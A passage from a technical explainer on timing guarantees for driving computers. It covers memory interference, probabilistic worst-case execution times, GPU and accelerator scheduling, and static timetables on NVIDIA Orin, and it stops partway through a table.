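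They then ran a test program on one core while three other cores were programmed to send all their requests to a single bank. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, the test program took 88 times as long as it did alone. The three cores were writing less than 440 MB/s between them, so a monitor measuring total traffic would have recorded little. Vision programs also slowed severely on all four computers in the study, including the Orin.

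Driving software is unlikely to produce such disruptive traffic by accident, so 88 is a poor estimate of what to expect in a vehicle. But a proven bound has to allow for that traffic unless something in the system prevents it.

The effects of more ordinary interference are also hard to predict. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) timed a small image-recognition network on a Jetson Orin Nano under two software libraries, TensorRT and ONNX Runtime. Heavy memory traffic mainly made the slowest runs slower with one library, but shifted the whole distribution of run times with the other. A margin derived with one library may therefore be wrong for the other, even on the same chip.

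Interference also grows when networks share a GPU. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a GPU workstation, the execution times of three networks varied far more when they ran together than when each ran alone. Each network usually finished within 200 ms, but the gap between combined perception results was usually more than 250 ms, and the longest exceeded 800 ms. Part of that delay is time spent waiting in the GPU's own queues, which is a scheduling problem.

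Chips also change their clock speed to save power or avoid overheating. If a core's clock slows by 20%, calculation takes 25% longer. The camera task's 6 ms of calculation would take 7.5 ms, and the whole job would take 11.5 ms instead of 10 ms, even if memory kept its normal speed. Tests on a cool day may never trigger this slowdown. The CPT testbed built by Liu and colleagues lets engineers set the clock policy, so they can at least test with the slowest clock the vehicle will use.

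### Limiting what other programs can do to memory

Engineers can make the hardware more predictable by rationing access to memory. *Analysis of Dynamic Memory Bandwidth Regulation in Multi-core Real-Time Systems* (2018) describes the usual method, which a tool called MemGuard made popular:

1. Engineers choose a short regulation period, such as 1 ms, and give each core a budget of memory accesses per period.
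2. Counters in the processor record how many accesses each core makes.
3. A core that uses up its budget has to stop until the period ends.
4. All the counters return to zero, and the next period begins.

Sullivan and colleagues tested bandwidth regulation on a simulated four-core chip. Three hostile cores made a program on the fourth take about 6.2 times as long without regulation and 1.1 times as long with it. The regulation limited the three cores to a shared budget of 53 MB/s, or about 830 accesses per millisecond, which is about 1% of the more than 5 GB/s they could read unregulated.

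The budget has to be this small because the regulator can't detect whether requests are going to one bank or many, so the limit must be safe even if they all go to one. Sullivan and colleagues instead give the three cores a separate budget of 53 MB/s for each of the eight banks. The protected program took at most 1.13 times as long, while ordinary programs on the regulated cores ran 5.74 times faster on average than under the single budget. The scheme needs extra circuits inside the shared cache, which would take up less than 0.5% of the chip's area and lower its maximum clock speed by 3%.

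Regulation limits the wait for main memory, but one program can still push another's data out of the shared cache. Cache partitioning prevents this by reserving parts of the cache for particular programs. A piece of data's address determines which part of the cache can hold it, so the operating system can partition the cache by controlling which addresses each program receives. Sullivan and colleagues gave half of the cache to the protected core and half to the other three. Partitioning leaves every program with a smaller cache, so some will access main memory more often even when nothing else is running.

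A vehicle's accelerators also need limits. In *Scheduling-Deployment Workflow for Autonomous RoboRacer Driving Stacks in the HAL4SDV Project*, Stammler, Scheidt and colleagues (2026) run the driving software of a one-tenth-scale racing car and use a hardware regulator beside custom accelerators that can change their budgets every few tens of microseconds. They also describe a stricter approach, phased execution, in which each core copies what it needs into private memory while no other core is using main memory, then computes without using main memory.

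Phased execution removes most interference, but the data has to fit in a core's private memory. Each core on the test platform has 256 KiB of private data memory. An uncompressed full-HD colour image is 6.2 MB, so one core would need at least 24 loads to process it.

### Attaching a probability to the bound

Researchers can't prove a bound for most driving computers, and a measured maximum has no stated reliability, so many attach a probability instead. A *probabilistic worst-case execution time* (pWCET) is a curve that gives, for every execution time x, an upper limit on the probability that a job takes longer than x. Engineers choose an acceptable probability and read the corresponding time off the curve. Cucu-Grosjean's *Statistical, Stochastic or Probabilistic (Worst-Case Execution) Execution Time?* presents this as a way to reduce the pessimism of planning for the worst case every time.

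Even a tiny probability per job adds up. Suppose a perception task runs ten times a second and each job has a 10⁻⁹ chance of exceeding its bound. It runs 36,000 jobs an hour, so the expected number of overruns is

36,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour

or one in about 28,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would have one roughly every three days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the safety target and on what the vehicle does after an overrun.

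Checking an overrun probability of 10⁻⁹ by counting overruns is impractical, because a billion jobs take more than three years at ten jobs a second. Engineers therefore extrapolate with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Burns and Edgar first applied it to execution times in 2000, according to *What Really is pWCET?* (Bozhko, Marković and colleagues, 2023).

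One common version sets a threshold u, keeps only the measurements above it and fits a curve to them:

P(X > x) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how far the slow runs spread, and ξ sets how quickly they become rarer. If ξ is negative, there is a longest possible time. If ξ is zero, the curve falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, extremely slow runs remain possible.

The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose one job in 100 takes longer than 20 ms, and σ is 1 ms.

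| ξ | Exceeded once in 10,000 jobs | Exceeded once in a billion jobs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 23.7 ms | 28.0 ms |
| 0 | 24.6 ms | 36.1 ms |
| 0.1 | 25.8 ms | 60.1 ms |

An engineer with 10,000 measurements has only about 100 above the threshold, too few to tell these three curves apart reliably. The curves differ by about 2 ms where there is data, but by 32 ms where the engineer needs an estimate.

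The choice of threshold matters as well, and Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, point out that there is no definitive rule for it. They build on an older method that needs no threshold. For any positive k,

P(X ≥ b) ≤ E(X^k)/b^k

where E means the average. If a task takes 10 ms on average, then with k = 1 the chance of taking 100 ms or more is at most 10%. Larger values of k usually give much tighter limits, so the method tries many and keeps the lowest.

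Toba and colleagues applied the method to timings from Autoware. It worked well for a lidar clustering callback, whose slow runs were never far from the rest. For a callback that estimates the vehicle's acceleration, which had occasional very slow runs, its bound for a probability of one in a thousand was about twice the longest measured time. They replaced X^k with functions that level off, so that a few extreme runs had less effect on the average, and got tighter bounds for such tasks.

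The inequality always holds for the true average, but engineers only have the average of their measurements. Toba and colleagues had to limit the choice of k to avoid underestimates.

### Slow jobs come together

Driving jobs aren't independent, which makes their probabilities harder to combine. Suppose 1% of camera jobs take 17 ms. If the jobs were independent, the chance that three particular jobs in a row are all slow would be one in a million. But if a crowded street causes the slowness, the next image will show the same street, and the chance is closer to 1%. The expected number of overruns an hour is the same in both cases, but correlated overruns come in bursts, and planning is late only when there is a burst.

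According to Bozhko and colleagues, Cucu-Grosjean argued in 2013 that an analysis using probabilistic worst-case execution times (pWCETs) needs no extra assumption of independence. Bozhko and colleagues show that the pWCET definition most researchers had adopted by 2019 is too weak to justify this, using an example from the surveys that introduced the definition. In the example, a program with a period of 50 time units cycles through four paths that take about 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, each varying by up to 2. A less urgent task needs 110 units of processor time by time 200.

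Four jobs of the program run in that time, one on each path. Together they need at least 92 units, which leaves at most 108 for the other task, so it always misses its deadline. The pWCET curve assigns equal probability to execution times of 12, 22, 32 and 42 units. An analysis that treats the four jobs as independent allows for several short ones in a row, so it gives the other task about a 25% chance of meeting its deadline.

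Bozhko and colleagues fix this with their own definition. It requires that engineers can divide everything that might happen into scenarios within which the job's execution time is independent of other jobs' execution times. The curve must then be a safe upper limit in each scenario separately. They proved, and checked with the proof assistant Coq, that an analysis that uses such a curve may treat jobs as independent.

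The repair can remove most of the curve's advantage over an ordinary worst case. In the four-path program, the scenario is the path the first job took, because it determines the path of every later job. The curve therefore has to cover the 40-unit path every time. Likewise, if "crowded street" is a scenario, the camera task's curve must be safe for crowded streets, however rare they are. The definition also does not tell engineers how to find the scenarios or measure the times within them.

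Overestimating how long jobs take can still hide missed deadlines if the scheduler allows one job's early finish to make another job late. Suppose a job takes 3 or 4 units of time with equal probability, and a later job misses its deadline only when the first takes 3. Engineers who cautiously assume 4 or 5 units will predict no misses, although the true chance of a miss is one in two.

### Tests that leave out the hard scenes

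Extrapolation also assumes that the tests resemble future driving. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) argues that execution times follow a well-behaved distribution for one path through a program, but not across different paths. If a rare road layout sends the program down a path that no test used, the fitted curve contains no information about that path.

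Reghenzani, Sciamanna and Fornaciari (2021), in *Run-time pWCET Estimation and Quality Monitoring*, accept that engineers can rarely observe every behaviour before deployment. They propose continuing to monitor execution times afterwards to find any that don't fit the estimate. This can correct a bound for later drives, but the monitor detects a new behaviour only after it has already occurred in the vehicle. Harder tests, like those Pham and colleagues generate, help earlier, but only for the difficulties that engineers think to include.

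Yano and Azumi argue that the scene largely determines the amount of work, so treating that amount as random is a mistake. Suppose one image in a million shows a scene so crowded that each job has a one in 1,000 chance of overrunning, and no other image causes an overrun. The average chance of an overrun is still 10⁻⁹ per job. But a vehicle that stays in the crowded scene, surrounded by people, can expect an overrun every 100 seconds, a million times the average rate.

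One approach expresses the work as a function of the scene and uses probability only for the variation that remains. Liu and colleagues' system does something similar while a job is running, counting the proposals after the first stage to predict how long the rest will take. Its predictions were over 91% accurate for all three networks tested. If the job is predicted to be late, the system can stop it and free the GPU.

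A prediction can reduce wasted work, but a crowded scene will still take a long time to process unless engineers limit the work itself. Balszun and colleagues say that an algorithm with no natural limit on its repetitions needs a limit written into the program, and the same applies to the number of proposals or tracked objects. A tracker that handles at most 50 objects has a maximum running time that engineers can calculate or at least test at full load. But if 60 people are at a crossing, it has to leave out ten, so engineers also have to show that it keeps the ones the vehicle might hit.

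## Scheduling work on GPUs and other accelerators

Even a network with a firm limit on its running time can finish late, because it may have to wait for the accelerator. Engineers choose the scheduling rule for a CPU core and can analyse its effects, but on a GPU the manufacturer's hardware and driver make most of the scheduling decisions. NVIDIA, whose GPUs run all the schedulers described below, has published few of the rules behind those decisions. The fourth premise, that the hardware and system software behave as the analysis assumes, is therefore hardest to establish on GPUs, where most perception runs.

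### From a CPU thread to the GPU and back

A GPU has hundreds or thousands of simple cores, grouped into streaming multiprocessors (SMs). NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin has 16 SMs with 128 cores each, according to Zhang and Mueller's *curtSCHED*. A function that runs on these cores is called a *kernel* (unrelated to an operating system kernel). Many threads execute the same kernel at once on different data. The threads form blocks, and each block runs on a single SM. *GPU Scheduling on the NVIDIA TX2*, by Amert, Otterness and colleagues, gives the example of adding two lists of 4,096 numbers with eight blocks of 512 threads.

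With CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, a typical piece of GPU work goes through these steps:

1. A CPU thread copies the input into memory that the GPU uses.
2. The thread launches one or more kernels into a *stream*, an ordered queue. Kernels in the same stream run one after another, while kernels in different streams may overlap.
3. Each launch call returns immediately, so the CPU thread can carry on. The GPU's hardware takes kernels from the streams and sends their blocks to SMs that have room.
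4. When the thread needs the result, it calls a synchronisation function and usually goes to sleep.
5. After the last kernel finishes, the GPU signals the CPU, and the operating system wakes the thread.

A neural network usually consists of many kernels. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UrgenGo*, counted 323 in one object detector. The CPU took 7 ms to launch them, and the GPU took 20 ms to run them. Launches normally overlap with execution, so the CPU runs ahead without tracking which kernel the GPU has reached. Synchronising after every kernel would provide this information, but each synchronisation takes 10 to 200 µs, and a typical kernel in their tests took less than 100 µs.

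### A long kernel ahead of an urgent one

Suppose an obstacle detector needs the whole GPU for 3 ms and must finish within 10 ms of its launch. It shares the GPU with a background program that trains a network on recent driving data. One of the training program's kernels takes 20 ms.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The CPU launches the training kernel, and its blocks fill every SM |
| 1 ms | The CPU launches the detection kernel, and the detector's thread goes to sleep |
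| 11 ms | The detection deadline passes |
| 20 ms | The training kernel finishes and the detection kernel starts |
| 23 ms | The detection kernel finishes and the GPU signals the CPU |

The detector has a response time of 22 ms, of which 3 ms is its own work. The other 19 ms is blocking time, as defined in the single-core analysis. A single badly timed training kernel can cause this delay, even on a GPU that is idle most of the time.

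Most kernels run for far less than 20 ms, but a neural network made of many kernels may have to wait many times. Zhu and colleagues' detector has 323 kernels, which take 20 ms in total. If a 0.1 ms kernel from another task ran before each of them, the detector would take about 52 ms.

### What researchers know about the hardware's rules

In 2017, Amert and colleagues experimentally worked out the GPU scheduling rules of the NVIDIA TX2, a small computer for autonomous machines. Its GPU had just two streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The researchers launched test kernels whose blocks only spun for one second, and recorded when and on which SM each block ran.

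The results depended on whether the CPU programs shared an address space. When they did, the GPU served their kernels in a form of first-in, first-out order. Amert and colleagues considered this order suitable for real-time analysis, although a kernel could be blocked while part of the GPU was free. When the programs ran as separate processes, the GPU switched between them in time slices, which added overhead and made execution times vary more. Stream priorities had no effect in that case.

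Published knowledge of newer chips is less complete. Zhang and Mueller describe three levels of scheduling on Orin. The top level divides time among applications by time slice and priority. Below it, one scheduler chooses among an application's streams and another sends blocks to SMs. Researchers have described the top level in detail, but the lower ones are proprietary. Black-box tests suggest that the stream scheduler handles work in the order it was submitted. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still treats the order of concurrent kernels as unpredictable and avoids relying on priorities. A guarantee that depends on the TX2 rules would need new experiments for every later chip, and possibly for every new driver.

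### Remedies and their costs

The table applies the common remedies to the detector, which becomes ready at 1 ms and has to finish by 11 ms.

| Remedy | Detection finishes at | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stream priority | 23 ms | Does not stop blocks that are already running |
| Preemption | 4.3 ms | Switching time, and control of the driver |
| Training kernel split into 2 ms pieces | 5 ms | More launches |
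| Half of the SMs for each task | 7 ms | Both tasks run more slowly, even when the other is idle |
| A lock that admits one task at a time | 23 ms | Small kernels leave most of the GPU idle |
| Holding back the training kernel | 4 ms | The scheduler must know that urgent work is coming |

A stream priority affects only blocks that have not started. The priority would help if the training kernel consisted of many short blocks, because the detector's blocks could start as the training blocks finished. The number of priority levels is also limited. The RTX 3070 Ti, the desktop GPU that Zhu and colleagues used, has six, so tasks of different urgency often share one. In their tests, an object detector's 95th-percentile latency rose by 30% when it shared the GPU with a second, lower-priority detector.

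The GPU can interrupt a running kernel when it switches between processes. By default, it gives each process a time slice in turn, regardless of urgency. Han, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Heterogeneous Scheduling for Autonomous Applications using Fine-grained, Multi-XPU Abstraction*, built priority scheduling on this mechanism for Orin. Their system, XAuto, uses the driver to disable the time slices of less urgent processes. Stopping one task and switching to another takes 275 µs on average. This is much shorter than a 20 ms kernel but longer than most kernels in a detector, and the average doesn't bound the worst case. Zhang and Mueller object to methods that modify the driver, because a new driver release can break those methods.

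Splitting a kernel creates more points at which urgent work can start. At Zhu and colleagues' rate of about 22 µs per launch, cutting the training kernel into ten pieces would add 0.2 ms of CPU time, and cutting it into 200 would add over 4 ms. Programmers also need the source code to split a kernel, but suppliers of driving software often deliver only compiled libraries.

NVIDIA offers two ways to divide a GPU. Multi-Process Service (MPS) can limit each program to a share of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), but the programs still compete for cache and memory. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) also divides the memory, but only into instances of a few fixed sizes. Zhang and Mueller tested both kinds of division. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, a detector in its own MIG instance ran equally fast with and without a training job running beside it. On a desktop GPU, they divided only the SMs, using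 a method other than MPS, and training still interfered with the detector.

If tasks must hold a lock to use the GPU, engineers can treat it as a shared resource and reuse the blocking analysis from CPU scheduling. When the lock serves tasks in priority order, an urgent task waits for at most one lower-priority task. The length of that wait depends on whether programmers hold the lock for one kernel or for a whole neural network. Amert and colleagues point out that embedded GPUs have little capacity to waste on running one small kernel at a time. For computers with several GPUs, a 2025 survey by Zou and colleagues describes k-exclusion locks, which up to k tasks can hold at once.

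### Proven bounds and the model behind them

*RTGPU* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides the SMs among tasks and provides a full response-time analysis. Each task has its own SMs, so its kernels never wait for another task's. The hardware would normally spread a kernel's blocks over every free SM, so RTGPU launches only as many long-lived blocks as the task has SMs, and each one works through several of the original blocks in turn. Interleaving work this way improved utilisation by 10% to 37%.

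Tasks can then still delay one another in two places: on the CPU, and on the connection that copies data to and from the GPU. The connection carries one copy at a time and cannot interrupt it. The analysis treats a task's time on the GPU as a gap in its use of the CPU, with a shortest and a longest length. For each stretch of CPU work, the worst-case response time R satisfies

R = C + Σ Wⱼ(R)

where C is the longest execution time of that stretch and Wⱼ(R) is the most CPU work that a higher-priority task j can fit into any interval of length R.

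The shortest GPU time matters because a task that finishes early on the GPU can delay lower-priority tasks on the CPU. Suppose a higher-priority task runs on the CPU for 2 ms, on the GPU for 3 to 8 ms, and on the CPU for another 2 ms. If the GPU takes 8 ms, the task uses at most 2 ms of CPU time in the first 7 ms. If the GPU takes 3 ms, the task uses 4 ms of CPU time in the same period. An analysis that considered only the longest GPU time would understate the delay to lower-priority tasks.

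RTGPU searches for a division of the SMs under which every task passes the test. This gives a proven bound for several tasks with hard deadlines, provided that each CPU stretch, copy and kernel stays within its stated limits. Zou and colleagues validated it on a desktop GPU, a GTX 1080 Ti. They counted a kernel's memory accesses as part of its execution time, so the guarantee still depends on a limit on memory contention.

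Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze scheduling within a single task whose kernels form a graph, where some kernels can run in parallel. If all the kernels launch at full width, they compete for streaming multiprocessors (SMs) in an order that nobody outside NVIDIA can predict. Their method divides the kernels into groups, runs one group at a time, and splits the SMs among the kernels in each group in proportion to their work.

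For example, suppose a GPU has six SMs, and two kernels that can run in parallel would take 8 ms and 4 ms on a single SM. The method gives the first kernel four SMs and the second two, so both finish in 2 ms. If a group leaves SMs free, the method fills them with a kernel from later in the graph, cutting it in two if it doesn't fit. Two SMs free for 2 ms can do 4 ms of single-SM work, so a 6 ms kernel would run 4 ms of its work then and the remaining 2 ms later.

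The execution time of a kernel that uses m of the GPU's M SMs is modelled as

C = max(t_min, ⌈m/M⌉ × L/m)

where L is its time on one SM and t_min is a floor set by memory speed. Because no group asks for more SMs than the GPU has, each group takes no longer than its slowest kernel. The bound for the whole task is the sum of these times. It remains valid when kernels finish early, because extra dependencies fix the order of the groups.

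On randomly generated graphs, the bound was up to 32.8% lower than one that assumes the kernels run one at a time. In one set of tests, it was on average 18.9% lower than an adapted version of Graham's bound. The method also shortened most measured runs. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, one benchmark's average run time fell from 65.1 to 51.2 ms and its longest from 85.6 to 74.3 ms. The benchmarks were standard numerical programs, not neural networks used for driving.

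This bound has a narrower scope than RTGPU's because it covers only one task running alone on the GPU. It also depends on the execution-time formula, in which a kernel on four SMs takes exactly a quarter of its single-SM time, or the floor if that is longer. Measured times may differ, especially when CPU cores are using the same memory. Both analyses prove that deadlines hold for a model of the GPU, and engineers must show separately that the model fits the chip.

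### Launching the most urgent work first

Zhu and colleagues' UrgenGo accepts that deadlines will be missed and tries to reduce how often. It works with closed software by replacing the CUDA library with a version that intercepts every launch. For each chain of tasks it calculates

urgency = 1/(t_arr + D − W − t)

where t_arr is when the sensor data arrived, D is the deadline, W is the estimated work remaining and t is the current time. The expression in brackets is the slack, the time the chain can still afford to lose.

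Suppose two chains have 120 ms deadlines and both received their data 60 ms ago, so each has 60 ms left. One needs 40 ms more work, so its slack is 20 ms and its urgency is 0.05 per ms. The other needs 10 ms, so its slack is 50 ms and its urgency is 0.02 per ms. Earliest-deadline-first scheduling would rank them equally.

UrgenGo chooses each task's stream priority based on its urgency, and reserves the highest priority for the most urgent tasks. If a less urgent task tries to launch a kernel while very urgent work is active, UrgenGo delays the launch and checks again every millisecond. It also synchronises after roughly every 0.5 ms of GPU work, to track progress without the overhead of checking each kernel. It abandons a chain that can no longer finish in time.

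The tests replayed recordings from a self-driving bus through ten task chains. At the standard load, UrgenGo missed 6.4% of deadlines, 54% fewer than the fixed-priority scheduler PAAM and 68% fewer than unmodified CUDA. On Orin, with the networks reduced to 8-bit arithmetic, it missed 7.8%, compared with 29.9% for unmodified CUDA. UrgenGo's interception and checks added about 1% to the running time of the networks tested.

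These are large improvements, but a chain that runs every 150 ms and misses 6.4% of its deadlines is late about once every 2.3 seconds. UrgenGo also can't interrupt a running kernel. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened their test kernels from 0.05 to 2 ms, keeping the total work the same, the miss rate rose by 4.9 percentage points.

Zhang and Mueller's curtSCHED protects real-time tasks from background work such as on-board training. It divides time into frames of 33.3 ms, one per camera image, and runs the real-time kernels first in each frame. A background kernel may run afterwards only if its predicted execution time fits into the rest of the frame. A statistical model of earlier runs predicts this time from the number of blocks and threads in the launch.

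Without the scheduler, running training alongside a detector more than halved the detector's average speed across the GPUs tested. Zhang and Mueller report that with the scheduler, at most 0.15% of deadlines were missed and the average speed was 27.6 frames a second against a target of 30. These two figures do not obviously agree, because missing 0.15% of frames would leave about 29.96 a second, whereas 27.6 is 8% below the target.

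One design allows three late frames in every 30, on the argument that neighbouring images are similar enough for a vehicle to tolerate the delay. But that limit is based on about 11,000 test images, and nothing in the design prevents the three late frames from being consecutive. At 30 frames per second, a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 3 m over three frames.

At first, between 1% and 3.2% of frames were late. Zhang and Mueller traced the delays to the CPU, where a standard C function that releases memory occasionally took hundreds of times longer than usual. An analysis of the GPU alone would have missed this problem. They fixed it by allocating the memory in advance.

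### Taking the CPU out of the loop

In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at NVIDIA describe a program that the CPU launches once and that then keeps running on the GPU, so the CPU no longer takes part in each processing cycle.

The network card writes camera data directly into GPU memory, where a small kernel checks for new frames. When one arrives, the GPU runs the processing kernels in a fixed order, writes out the result and returns to checking. If there is no new frame, it sleeps briefly and checks again. The CPU only sets up and supervises the program, so a delay in Linux or the CUDA driver cannot hold up a frame.

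Sinha and colleagues tested this with a camera connected to a monitor, not in a vehicle. An LED in front of the camera lit up at the start of a frame, a light sensor on the monitor detected when the light appeared there, and one clock timed both events. The baseline also sent images directly to GPU memory, but a CPU thread launched the work for each frame.

| | CPU launches each frame | GPU-resident |
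|---|---|---|
| Average, camera to display | 16.2 ms | 12.81 ms |
| Slowest, camera to display | 18.83 ms | 13.35 ms |
| Jitter, camera to display | 4.83 ms | 0.66 ms |
| Jitter of the software processing alone | 1.70 ms | 0.01 ms |

CPU stalls can delay GPU work even when the thread that launches it has a core to itself. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues ran five small image-recognition networks from such a thread while other programs kept the disk and memory busy. One network normally took about 0.8 ms, but a rare stall on the CPU side raised its jitter to 98 ms. With GPU-resident execution, the jitter of all five networks stayed between 9 and 86 µs.

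The paper reports measurements and does not prove a bound, but it does identify what a bound would need. A frame that arrives just after a check has to wait for the next one. That wait lasts for one pass of the checking code plus the sleep interval or the longest processing time, whichever is greater. If processing takes up to 10 ms, a frame could wait about 10 ms and then need another 10 ms for its own processing. Engineers would still need a worst-case time for the processing kernels, and Sinha and colleagues do not control interference in the GPU's cache and memory. Latency rose when they went from one such program to five, even though each had its own SMs.

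The design also requires fixed clock speeds, memory allocated in advance and a share of the SMs that no other program can use. It doesn't yet define how two GPU-resident programs exchange data. Connecting it to motor controllers over a vehicle network is future work, so the design doesn't yet cover the path to the brakes.

### Spreading the stages over several engines

A driving computer has other accelerators that can take over some of the GPU's work. Orin has two deep-learning accelerators (DLAs), which run only neural networks, and a programmable vision accelerator for operations such as filtering images. It also has two image compositors, which resize and reshape images. A camera detector could prepare an image on a compositor, run its network on a DLA and finish the calculation on a CPU core.

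Developers tend to run every network on the GPU because it is usually the fastest processor for each one, but splitting the networks between the GPU and a deep learning accelerator (DLA) can finish them all sooner. Suppose two independent networks each take 10 ms on the GPU or 16 ms on a DLA. Running both on the GPU, one after the other, takes 20 ms, while running one on each processor at the same time takes 16 ms.

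Han and colleagues automate this decision in XAuto. Developers divide each program into stages and supply a version of each stage for every engine that can run it. XAuto measures the longest time each version takes on recorded data. It then solves an optimisation problem that assigns every stage to one engine and looks for the earliest finish of the whole graph, under these constraints:

- No stage starts before the stages it depends on have finished.
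- The time between a stage's start and finish is at least its measured longest execution time on the chosen engine.
- In any interval, the work assigned to an engine fits into the length of that interval.

Stages that finish earlier in the solution get higher priority. At run time, XAuto enforces these priorities by preemption on the CPU, GPU and DLAs. A switch on a DLA takes 132 µs on average, about half as long as on the GPU.

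In a test on a perception system with two cameras and a lidar, ROS 2 had a 99th-percentile latency of 42.0 ms with every network on the GPU. XAuto moved the front camera's obstacle detector and the traffic-light detector to the DLAs and reached 26.1 ms. A standard heuristic chose a different assignment and reached 30.1 ms with the same scheduler. For graphs of up to 20 stages, finding the best assignment took less than a minute, which is acceptable because engineers do it before deployment.

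The DLAs support only some types of network layer, so Han and colleagues had to modify some networks to run on a DLA and divide others between a DLA and the GPU.

Han and colleagues describe the resulting latency bounds as deterministic, but the bounds are accurate only if the measured execution times are. The profiler runs one stage at a time on each engine to avoid interference, whereas in the vehicle all the engines use the same memory at once. They acknowledge that such interference, overheating and unusual input can make the profile inaccurate. NVIDIA's own static scheduler also plans from execution times supplied in advance.

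### One large model on the GPU

End-to-end driving models simplify the assignment of work to accelerators but make timing harder. Many of the newest models are vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with a language model and output a trajectory. Their inference times range from 99 ms for NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 to 4 s for the slowest model that Huang and colleagues timed, though few published figures come from a production vehicle's computer.

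Saito and colleagues' production computer processes images at a higher rate by overlapping work on successive images. A single large model that fills one GPU gains much less from this overlap, because a second inference that starts before the first has finished competes with it for the same SMs.

A 99 ms inference every 100 ms uses 99% of the GPU. If the vehicle also runs a separate obstacle detector as a safety check, and the detector needs the GPU for 5 ms every 33 ms, the total demand is 114% and no scheduling rule can fit both tasks on the GPU.

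Running the large model every 200 ms brings the total down to 65%. If the detector has priority and can interrupt immediately, the recurrence used for CPU tasks gives the large model a response time of

99 + ⌈119/33⌉ × 5 = 119 ms

Adding two 275 µs switches for each interruption brings the total to about 121 ms, well within the new period. If the detector had to wait for a complete inference instead, it could take 104 ms and fall three camera frames behind.

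The detector does not have to wait that long even without true preemption, because a large model also consists of many kernels. Zhu and colleagues ran a language model with 1,106 kernels alongside perception tasks, and UrgenGo kept the overall miss rate below 5%. That model only talked to passengers, so its deadline was based on human reading speed, about five tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A driving model, by contrast, has to finish its whole trajectory before the vehicle can use it.

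Dividing the SMs between the large model and the detector is another option, but it slows both. If the large model gets three quarters of the SMs and speed falls in proportion, its run time rises from 99 ms to 132 ms. The detector never waits for the large model's kernels, but it takes 20 ms on the remaining quarter instead of 5 ms.

Models that write out their reasoning add further variation in running time, because they generate one token at a time and the number of tokens can vary. Suppose a model needs 60 ms to process the images and compute a trajectory, plus 2 ms for each token of reasoning. With 20 tokens it takes 100 ms, and with 60 it takes 180 ms. Engineers can set a maximum number of tokens, but they must then test how the vehicle drives when the reasoning is cut short. A fixed maximum would also help fit such a model into GPU-resident execution, which needs a fixed sequence of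 kernels. Sinha and colleagues mention robot action models as a future use of GPU-resident execution.

The *Beyond Planning* experiments showed that when the large model is slowed to five results a second, the vehicle needs a fast control path that issues new commands between results. The control task can provide this path if it runs on its own CPU core and reads the latest finished trajectory. If it waits for the GPU's completion signal instead, every long inference delays steering and braking.

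## Timetables computed before the vehicle drives

A static schedule is a timetable, computed before the vehicle drives, that fixes which task runs on which processor and in what order. UrgenGo and curtSCHED instead choose the next piece of GPU work while the vehicle is driving.

NVIDIA's *System Task Manager (STM)*, which introduces the company's static scheduler for the Orin chip, gives the main argument for this approach. A program's running time on such a chip depends on what other software is doing, such as holding locks or using memory, and on the state of the hardware, such as what the caches hold. If each engine has its own scheduler that picks and interrupts jobs as it goes, the number of possible combinations of these conditions grows enormously, and engineers have to validate the timing of all of them. A timetable removes most of these combinations, so tests cover a larger share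 of what can happen on the road and give stronger support to claims about timing.

A timetable allows jobs to run in only one order. Without one, ten independent jobs on one core could run in 3,628,800 different orders, even if none interrupts another.

A fixed order also prevents the anomalies that Graham found. Each job waits only for the previous job on its core and the jobs it depends on, so finishing a job early can't delay any later job. In the nine-job example on three cores, making every job one unit shorter delayed the finish from 12 to 13. If each core keeps to its original list, the shorter jobs finish at 10. Engineers can calculate the timetable once, with every job at its longest, to get an upper bound on the finish time.

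But this reasoning assumes that a job's execution time doesn't depend on what runs beside it. If a job finishes early, the next one may overlap with a different program and compete with it for memory. A timetable fixes the order of jobs, but their execution times still vary with the scene and memory traffic.

### From a graph of tasks to a timetable

Engineers describe their software to STM as a compute graph. NVIDIA's *Compute Graph And Constraints* defines each node as one task on one hardware engine. For each task, engineers state:

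- an upper bound on its execution time
- the tasks that must finish before it starts
- the engine it needs, and any locks
- optionally, an earliest start time and a priority for breaking ties.

GPU work appears as two tasks, one that submits the work from a CPU core and one that runs on the GPU. Each task has its own execution-time bound, so STM can schedule another task on the core while the GPU is busy.

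The locks exist only for planning. For example, engineers can define a lock called "memory bus" and attach it to every task that uses memory heavily, so that STM never schedules two of those tasks at once. This controls interference coarsely, because a task either has the lock or waits. The 2026 workflow that Stammler and colleagues built for their model racing car allows finer control by giving each task a share of the memory bandwidth for each phase of its work. The shares in use at any moment may not total more than 100%.

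Before deployment, engineers run the schedule compiler, which turns the graph into a timetable. In the vehicle, the STM runtime makes the tasks on all engines follow the planned order and logs what happened. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* recommends using those logs to adjust the graph or the code and compile again.

According to NVIDIA's *Execution*, STM runs only one task at a time on each engine so that the operating system cannot affect the order of competing tasks. As with a GPU lock, the drawback is that a small kernel leaves most of the GPU idle.

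Finding a good timetable is much harder than checking one. Stammler and colleagues' program chooses a start time, a processor and a version of the code for every job. It uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes and becomes less likely over time to accept ones that make the timetable worse. A candidate timetable gets penalties for overlapping jobs, excess memory use, broken dependencies and unsuitable processors, and small bonuses for finishing early or leaving a processor free. All the bonuses together are smaller than the smallest penalty, so any timetable with a total of zero or less is valid. If the search fails, a valid timetable may still exist.

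### Frame rates in the timetable

STM divides the hardware into partitions that repeat at their own rates and share no cores or engines. NVIDIA calls them hyperepochs. Its main example has two:

| Partition | Hardware | Repeats every | Work in each repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
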